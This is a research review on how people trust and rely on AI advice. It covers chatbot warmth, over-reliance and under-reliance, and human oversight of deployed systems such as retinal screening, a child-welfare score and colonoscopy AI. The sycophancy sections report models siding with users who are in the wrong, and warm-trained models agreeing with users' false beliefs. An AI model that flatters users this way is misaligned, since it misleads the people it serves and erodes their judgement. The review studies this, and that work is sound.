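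The data for single countries are too limited to support much policy. Each country had only about 100 people per version. Three versions were each compared with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of these would look significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The researchers call these results exploratory. The overall result for the trust game, which pools all six countries, is much more reliable.

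The finding is secure only for short text chats about harmless subjects. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for medical advice, crisis support, or systems that speak. Even their least human-like version ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so the versions differed less than a chatbot differs from a bare numerical score such as 0.93. Because of an upload error, the analysis plan for the second experiment was not public before data collection began. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells chatbots.

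### Why ratings of trust sometimes rise

Experiments that rely on ratings have found that warmth raises trust. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. The exchanges came from only 115 people, whose average age was about 21. Each person rated nine versions of the chatbot on seven-point scales.

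The researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to low, medium or high for half of the participants. For the other half, they varied its cognitive empathy (appearing to understand what the user thinks or feels) and its affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling).

| Raised from lowest to highest level | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
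| Competence | not significant | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant |

A chatbot's competence raised trust almost four times as much as its warmth did, but didn't make it seem significantly more human. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without raising trust. Designers can therefore produce either effect without the other.

The results give some support to the idea that people infer competence from a friendly manner. People rated the warmest chatbot 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, although the researchers had set warmth and competence independently. This effect was small compared with the 2.97-point difference from changing competence itself.

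Nearly all of warmth's effect on trust came from the increase from low to medium warmth. The increase from medium to high made no significant difference. Coldness may therefore reduce trust, while friendliness beyond ordinary politeness adds little. This would help reconcile the result with the null result of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, whose less sociable chatbot was factual but not especially cold. The procedures also differed. Kadambi and colleagues showed each person all nine versions, which made the contrasts obvious and may have led people to guess what the researchers expected. In the larger experiment, each person met only one version.

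A third experiment, in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), involved a decision with more at stake. In it, 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had either a human photo or a picture of a computer, either the name David or a bot number, and either a conversational or a machine-like style.

The conversational style made the adviser seem more human by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and the photo by 0.20. The name made no difference. None of the three significantly changed people's trust in the adviser's competence or in its warmth and goodwill.

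Yet the more human people found the adviser, the more they tended to trust it, with correlations of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for a more emotional kind of trust. Reani and colleagues infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. But the researchers did not directly control how human each person found it. Someone who likes chatbots may rate the same adviser as both more human and more trustworthy, which would produce the correlations even if neither impression caused the other.

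The experiment can't rule out the indirect effect either, because the effect would be too small to detect reliably. The conversational style raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. If the 0.59 correlation between perceived human-likeness and emotional trust were entirely causal, emotional trust would rise by about 0.18 × 0.59, or 0.10 standard deviations. With about 630 people in each group, an experiment would miss an effect of that size about half the time. Adding a photo and a conversational tone to a financial chatbot will probably change trust very little, if at all.

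### What ratings, trust games and wrong answers measure

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things under the name of trust.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | What people say about their attitude | Whether they would act on it |
| Trust game | How much money people risk on the system's generosity | Whether they believe its factual claims |
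| Acceptance of wrong answers | How often people give up a right answer for a wrong one | Why they did so |

A person could describe a chatbot as kind and trustworthy, refuse to send it any points in a game, and still accept its wrong advice about a medicine dose. These responses would be consistent if the person liked its tone, expected a self-interested player to keep the points, and assumed that a computer knows about doses.

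The hypothesis is that human cues cause over-reliance, so the most important measure is how often people accept wrong answers. None of the three chatbot experiments measured this. A direct test would give two groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice, one in a friendly style and the other in a plain style. If friendliness causes over-reliance, the friendly group would abandon more of their own right answers than the plain group when the advice is wrong.

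### Agreement persuades more than tone

Research on flattery comes closer to that test. AI researchers usually call it sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or validating them when they don't deserve it. Sycophancy is about the content of a reply and warmth is about its tone, so a chatbot can have either one without the other.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models sided with users. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Tossing a coin would give about the same figure, but chance can't explain why the models also endorsed people's actions far more often than human advisers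 did on ordinary requests for advice.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The reply was written in a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. People who read a reply that took their side rated themselves as more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The style had no significant effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

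This experiment is the best available evidence on whether a friendly tone makes bad advice more persuasive, and it showed no such effect. It isn't a pure test of over-reliance, because a forum's verdict on who is right in a quarrel is less certain than the correct dose of a medicine. In another experiment, 801 people read replies that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. The attribution made no significant difference to the same two judgements, so telling users they are talking to a machine may not protect them from flattery.

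In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, a human-like style raised moral trust (the belief that the chatbot has integrity and goodwill) by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply disagreed with the user. The estimates imply that it lowered moral trust slightly, by about 0.2 points, when the reply took the user's side. A friendly manner may make criticism seem well meant but make flattery seem a little insincere.

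In the last experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares those whose chatbot took their side with those whose chatbot did not.

| Outcome | Difference when the chatbot took the user's side |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability and reliability | 8% higher |
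| Trust in its morality | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The researchers had instructed the comparison group's chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so it was not neutral. Part of each difference between the groups may therefore come from people disliking the criticism, and the experiment can't show how much effect flattery has compared with an even-handed reply. People did trust the chatbot more when it agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence of reliability because it had been instructed to agree with everyone.

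Participants did not seem to notice the flattery, since they described the flattering and the critical chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to remove flattery because it brings users back. Training on people's ratings can also reinforce it.

### Training for warmth and its cost in accuracy

If tone alone barely changes people's judgement, giving a chatbot a name or a photo is probably harmless, because neither changes the model. Making its writing warmer could still do harm, because developers often do this by training the model further, which changes the same weights that produce its factual answers.

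Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured how training models to sound warmer affects their accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

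The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher. The increase was largest for medicine, at 8.6 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss it in an interested tone.

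The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Question with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question with a false belief | 11 points |
| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

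A user with a false belief might ask, "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both versions of each model made more mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer, but the warm version was more likely to agree with it. This problem was worst when the mistaken user was also sad. Messages from sad, mistaken users are probably more common among people who use chatbots as companions, many of them young, than among people who use them to write software.

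Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, so they had not simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

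Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing often combines warmth with a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns one also learns the other. Another explanation is that GPT-4o softened some facts when it rewrote the replies. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals, which would catch frequent changes but could miss rare ones. They also instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell in some cases, but less than after retraining and not consistently, which suggests that the rewritten replies can't be the whole explanation.

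All five models date from 2024. Large developers now use more elaborate training and may be able to reward warmth and accuracy together, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many companies that build companion and counselling apps to keep using simple methods like those in the study.

These extra errors matter even if warmth doesn't change trust. Suppose people follow 80% of a chatbot's medical answers, whether the answers are right or wrong and whatever the chatbot's tone. If the plain version gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, its users act on 16 wrong answers. If the warm version gets 27 wrong, they act on about 22. A questionnaire or a trust game would show no change in trust, but calibrated trust would have fallen along with the chatbot's accuracy.

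Users can't easily make that adjustment, because they notice the change in tone but don't see the new error rate. The company can measure the error rate, but standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed most of this problem. After changing a chatbot's personality, a company would need to retest it on messages like those its users send, including some from people who are sad or have the facts wrong.

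## Experiments on how much weight people give AI advice

People can rely too heavily on an AI even when it has no name, photo or friendly manner. Being given a ready answer to a hard question may be enough to make them do so. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore advice that is better than their own judgement.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always reply "I don't know". Some people could also consult an AI. The researchers chose details that written sources rarely mention, so that a language model trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step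 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some were paid according to their results.

| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
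| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 | 38 | 74 |

The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups should have had similar knowledge of films. The fall from 28% to 10% therefore means that people gave the AI's wrong answer even to many questions they would have got right alone. Whether they had asked for advice made little difference. When the answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines, the share of "I don't know" replies still fell from 35% to 1%.

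In the paid groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. Payment made people consult the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and get more answers right, but it did not significantly change how often they declined to answer. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question. The share of "I don't know" replies rose from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it, so people with the AI became somewhat more cautious but were still far less cautious than people without it.

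At these rates, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Going by the table, the paid group without the AI lost about 1 cent per question and the paid group with it lost about 6 cents, so both would have done better to decline every question. But someone who really had a 74% chance of being right should answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people who see a fluent answer need to feel less sure before they reply. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people needed to feel just as sure as before but greatly overestimated the AI's knowledge of films.

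The experiments needed rigged questions to isolate deference. If the AI had usually been right, accepting its answers would have been sensible, and fewer "I don't know" replies would not have been a bad sign. But because the questions were rigged, the experiments can't show how often deference does harm. If people scored 90% when the AI was right and 10% when it was wrong, they would beat their unaided score of 28% whenever the AI was right on more than about 23% of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. With one of those models, the same deference would probably have raised people's scores. Participants never saw the model's name, so they may have expected it to be as accurate as the chatbots they normally use.

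### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied whether the AI's advice was right. They call it cognitive surrender when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random, with a short, confident justification.

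In the first experiment, people working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. People who could consult the AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles and followed 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. People who reported more trust in AI consulted it more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

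The 80% figure probably overstates how much people surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was the intuitive one, so some people would have given it anyway. The people who chose to consult the AI may also have been the ones who were stuck. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is better evidence that the AI's wrong advice caused errors. Access to the AI still improved accuracy slightly overall, although half of the advice was wrong. The average of 71% and 32% is about 51%, or 5 points better than people did alone.

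In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. They also accepted right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Forced reflection made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. But even with payment and feedback, people solved 46% of the puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no AI.

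The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Still, people can check the bat-and-ball answer by adding two prices, while those who have forgotten a film must look elsewhere to check an answer. This may be why payment alone had less effect in the film experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like cues cause cognitive surrender.

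### When people ignore good advice

Statistical formulas often predict better than human experts, but people may still prefer the expert. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that seeing a formula make forecasts made people less willing to use it, even when they saw it outperform a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the formula more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers reported that people will use an imperfect formula if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A hospital might therefore get radiologists to accept a classifier by letting them adjust its scores, but the adjustments would not necessarily improve the scores.

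Other researchers have found the reverse, which they call algorithm appreciation. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They measured this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

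Someone who first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 46 has given the advice a weight of 6/20, or 30%. People tend to give all advice too little weight, so they can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. Dietvorst and colleagues may have found different results because their participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes.

People also tend to give AI advice less weight when they are more confident in their own judgement. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21, with advice from an AI. They gave the advice about 3.4 percentage points more weight for every 10 points of extra accuracy they attributed to the AI, and 2.8 points less for every 10 points of extra confidence in their own judgement. These are correlations, but they suggest why professionals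 may be slow to accept advice.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although extra contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Fact-checkers in another experiment also made too little use of an AI, mainly because they acted as if their own information was more accurate than it was, according to an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Evidence that an AI is accurate should help people who underuse AI because they underrate it, but people who overrate themselves may first need to see their own error rate.

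### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues found a second error, which was that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own evidence. Suppose that pneumonia is as likely as not before anyone looks at a film. A radiologist's reading then gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of pneumonia (75%), and a classifier gives odds of 4 to 1 (80%). If the two rely on independent evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds to give 12 to 1, or 92%. But if the classifier's evidence already contains everything the radiologist noticed, the radiologist's reading adds nothing, and the right answer is 4 to 1, or 80%. In general, the shared part should count only once:

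combined odds = person's odds × AI's odds ÷ odds from the shared evidence

If the shared evidence alone gives odds of 2 to 1, the answer is 6 to 1, or 86%.

Failing to account for the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own is called correlation neglect, and it can make a person's judgment worse than it would be without the AI. Suppose an X-ray shows five equally strong signs, two for pneumonia and three against, and the classifier detects only the two in favour. A radiologist who sees all five but treats the classifier's verdict as new evidence counts those two signs twice. That makes four for pneumonia and three against, so the radiologist wrongly diagnoses pneumonia.

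Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model that separates this error from giving the AI too little weight. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap completely reaches

combined odds = person's odds × (AI's odds)^β

where β is the weight given to the AI. A β of 1 produces the 12 to 1 in the first example.

The estimate comes from records of online workers who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. The workers' β was 0.285, meaning they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule warrants. Yet the AI's help raised their accuracy from 61% to 82%.

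Both results can be true because strong evidence can change someone's mind even at a reduced weight. If each question is a choice between two answers, a worker who is right 61% of the time has odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of their own answer. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, which gives odds of 7.6 to 1. A weight of 0.285 shrinks those odds to about 1.8 to 1, which is still enough for the worker to switch.

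Workers lost some accuracy by giving GPT-4o too little weight. With its help they were right 85% of the time, about 3 percentage points below GPT-4o alone. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they followed GPT-4o 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using the worker's stated confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on each question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and scored 2.6 points higher than the workers. With Llama, the same kind of rule scored 1.4 points lower than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because workers could read Llama's reply and judge its reasoning, while the rule could not.

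Giving the AI too little weight can partly make up for ignoring the overlap. In the radiologist's case, a weight of 0.285 gives combined odds of about 4.5 to 1, or 82%. That is nearly right if the classifier's evidence contains all of the radiologist's, but much too low if the two are independent. The workers already had only an estimated 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, so double counting was a minor problem in their data.

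The "quarter" may overstate how stubborn the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence on a question by running the model up to 50 times and counting how often it was right, but the workers had no such record. Someone who doesn't know how reliable an AI is on a particular question has good reason to give its answer less weight than someone who does.

### Showing how sure the AI is

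Developers could show users how confident a model is in its answers. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, so that uncertain answers sounded uncertain. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judging the answers better doesn't guarantee that people would act on them more wisely.

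A developer can also disclose how often a system is right overall. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people read transcripts from a game show and judged who was telling the truth. When they had a poor AI adviser and weren't told how accurate it was, they did worse than they would have done alone. Their performance recovered once they were told. A good adviser helped them with or without disclosure. Disclosing accuracy is therefore most useful for bad systems, though their vendors have the least reason to do it.

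Confidence scores for single answers were less helpful in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). In one part of each game, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They missed right suggestions more often (3.9%) than they gave up right answers for wrong suggestions (1.7%). When players and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. For a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine, one AI suggested carbon with 93% confidence, while another gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%.

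Gor and colleagues blame poor calibration, but even perfectly calibrated confidence scores can be unhelpful when the user and the AI disagree. Suppose a player and an AI each get 90 of 100 questions right, their mistakes are independent, and the AI reports 90% confidence every time. Both are right on 81 questions, only the player is right on 9, and only the AI is right on 9. The AI's confidence is accurate overall, but when the two disagree, the AI is right at most half the time. A user therefore has to compare the AI's confidence with their own reliability, which the screen doesn't show.

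An AI's agreement can also mislead people. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to use a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The players seem to have treated the agreement as strong confirmation. With practice, the teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds.

### When the pair beats the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. They fell short on decision tasks and did better on content-creation tasks. The workers who used GPT-4o also did worse than the better partner alone, although its advice helped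 them a great deal.

The experiments may underestimate how well people could learn to use AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same body of research and found that most studies never told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better than either partner alone when participants received both explanations and this feedback, but tended to do worse than the better partner when they received explanations without it. The studies also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference, but it is consistent with the improvement that Shaw and Nave found.

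Another option is to have software do the weighting instead of people. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond AI advice* that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. A hospital could record the radiologist's verdict before the classifier's output appears and have software combine the two. The software would need an estimate of how much the radiologist's evidence overlaps with the classifier's. The radiologist would also lose the chance to read the AI's reasons and spot a mistake, which may be what helped the workers who used Llama.

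### Why both errors occur

People deferred to the AI a good deal in all three experiments with language models below, but the results differed greatly.

| Task | AI right | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film questions, unpaid | Almost never | 28% | 10% |
| Puzzles, first experiment | About half the time | 46% | About 51% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 88% (GPT-4o), 79% (Llama) | 61% | 82% |

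People relied too much on AI when they followed wrong advice on the puzzles 80% of the time, and too little when they followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Yet both results could come from much the same behaviour, by people who couldn't tell how good the advice was. If so, whether they over-relied or under-relied depends on how good the AI's advice was.

The task also matters, because it determines how much people know before they see the advice. Most people remember little about a turtle in an animated film, so they readily accept a confident answer about it. Radiologists, fact-checkers and trivia players have their own evidence and reasons to believe it, so they tend to give the advice too little weight.

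Higher stakes helped most where people could check the advice, as in the earlier experiments with mazes and ambiguous images. People who received payment and feedback rejected twice as much wrong advice on puzzles they could check, but payment made a smaller difference with films they couldn't remember.

A chatbot user may be able to check only some of the answers they get in a conversation. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller can check the answer against the leaflet in the packet, and has good reason to, because an overdose is dangerous. If the same person asks what is causing their headaches, they may have nothing to check the answer against. How much weight that answer deserves then depends on how often the chatbot is right about such questions, which the user seldom knows.

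## How human supervision works in deployed systems

Unlike participants in an experiment, people who supervise a working system may do it for years, alongside other duties, with patients or pedestrians depending on them. Companies and governments often say these supervisors make a fallible system safe to use, but few researchers have checked how many of the system's errors they catch.

### An accurate eye test that clinics struggled to use

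Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so Thai clinics photograph diabetic patients' eyes. Traditionally, a nurse looks at the photographs and then sends them to an eye specialist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a Google system to grade the photographs on the spot. In earlier tests, the system had performed about as well as specialists.

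Nurses in the clinics often took photographs in rooms they could not darken, and the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as unreadable. The clinic then had to refer the patient to a specialist, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. Slow internet connections also delayed results. At some clinics, nurses discouraged patients from taking part because an unnecessary referral could mean a long journey.

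Rejecting a poor image is a form of deferral and a sensible precaution, but the rejection sent the patient elsewhere instead of leaving the decision to the nurse in the room. Letting nurses overrule the system would also have been risky. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they read the photographs. Most felt able to spot the disease but did not know how to judge its severity.

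A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened the patient's sight. Retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure, so the system didn't save them any reading. Nearly a third of the patients needed a referral, for reasons including disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight.

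### Hotline workers and a faulty risk score

Supervisors caught many errors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the workers a model that scores most reports from 1 to 20 based on the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the score for removal risk is 18 or more, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

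The county later discovered that some of the model's inputs had been wrong. Database queries had returned zeros instead of details of a family's history, which made some scores too low and others too high, though most were still close to correct. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The fault let them study how workers responded to wrong scores about real children, which no ethics board would have let them test by experiment.

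The table covers reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of those investigated that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated the underestimated cases about twice as often as the other group, although following the score would have meant investigating both groups equally often. The underestimated cases also turned out to need help more often. Workers were less successful at discounting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the screen marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

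The workers had information that the model lacked. They had heard the call, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The fault affected the score but not their other evidence. A radiologist who has only the film that the classifier analysed is less likely to catch its mistakes.

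The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They would have produced much the same pattern by judging each case mainly on the call and the records. But they did not ignore the model. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases with the highest recalculated risk, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, because some inputs changed as the county learned more about a family after the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this to have had little effect. The result also does not show that workers can catch a model's ordinary mistakes, where the inputs are correct but the prediction is wrong, because the records may contain nothing to alert them.

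De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the model came into use would do as well. New workers might never learn to decide without a score, and experienced ones might lose the ability without practice.

### Does using AI wear down skill?

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The date determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

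*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies performed without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

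Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes at the time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were at least 60, but the new patients may have differed in other ways.

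The AI-assisted examinations in the later period are also hard to interpret. They found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced, but chance could explain the difference. The doctors may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. In unaided examinations, the average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

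*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

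| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant rise was among the less experienced doctors, from 31.9% to 39.5%. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The loss would still matter in a hospital that plans to keep its AI, because it needs doctors who can notice what the AI misses.

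The trial can't rule out a small loss of skill. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden some decline. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The estimate for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, but not with the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma that Budzyń and colleagues estimated.

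Detection rates may also fail to capture the outcomes that matter most to patients. A letter about a three-year Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), accepts that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall, but notes that examinations without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient as those with it. One possible reason is that the AI draws doctors' attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths. The study was observational, so the two groups of patients may also have differed in ways that the matching did not account for.

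### The test car in Tempe

Unlike a doctor performing an AI-assisted colonoscopy, a person who monitors a self-driving car may have nothing to do for hours and then have to act within seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

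| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down to where her phone lay |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a bend, with the pedestrian in an attentive driver's normal field of view |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could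 still prevent the crash entirely.

The design therefore relied on the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

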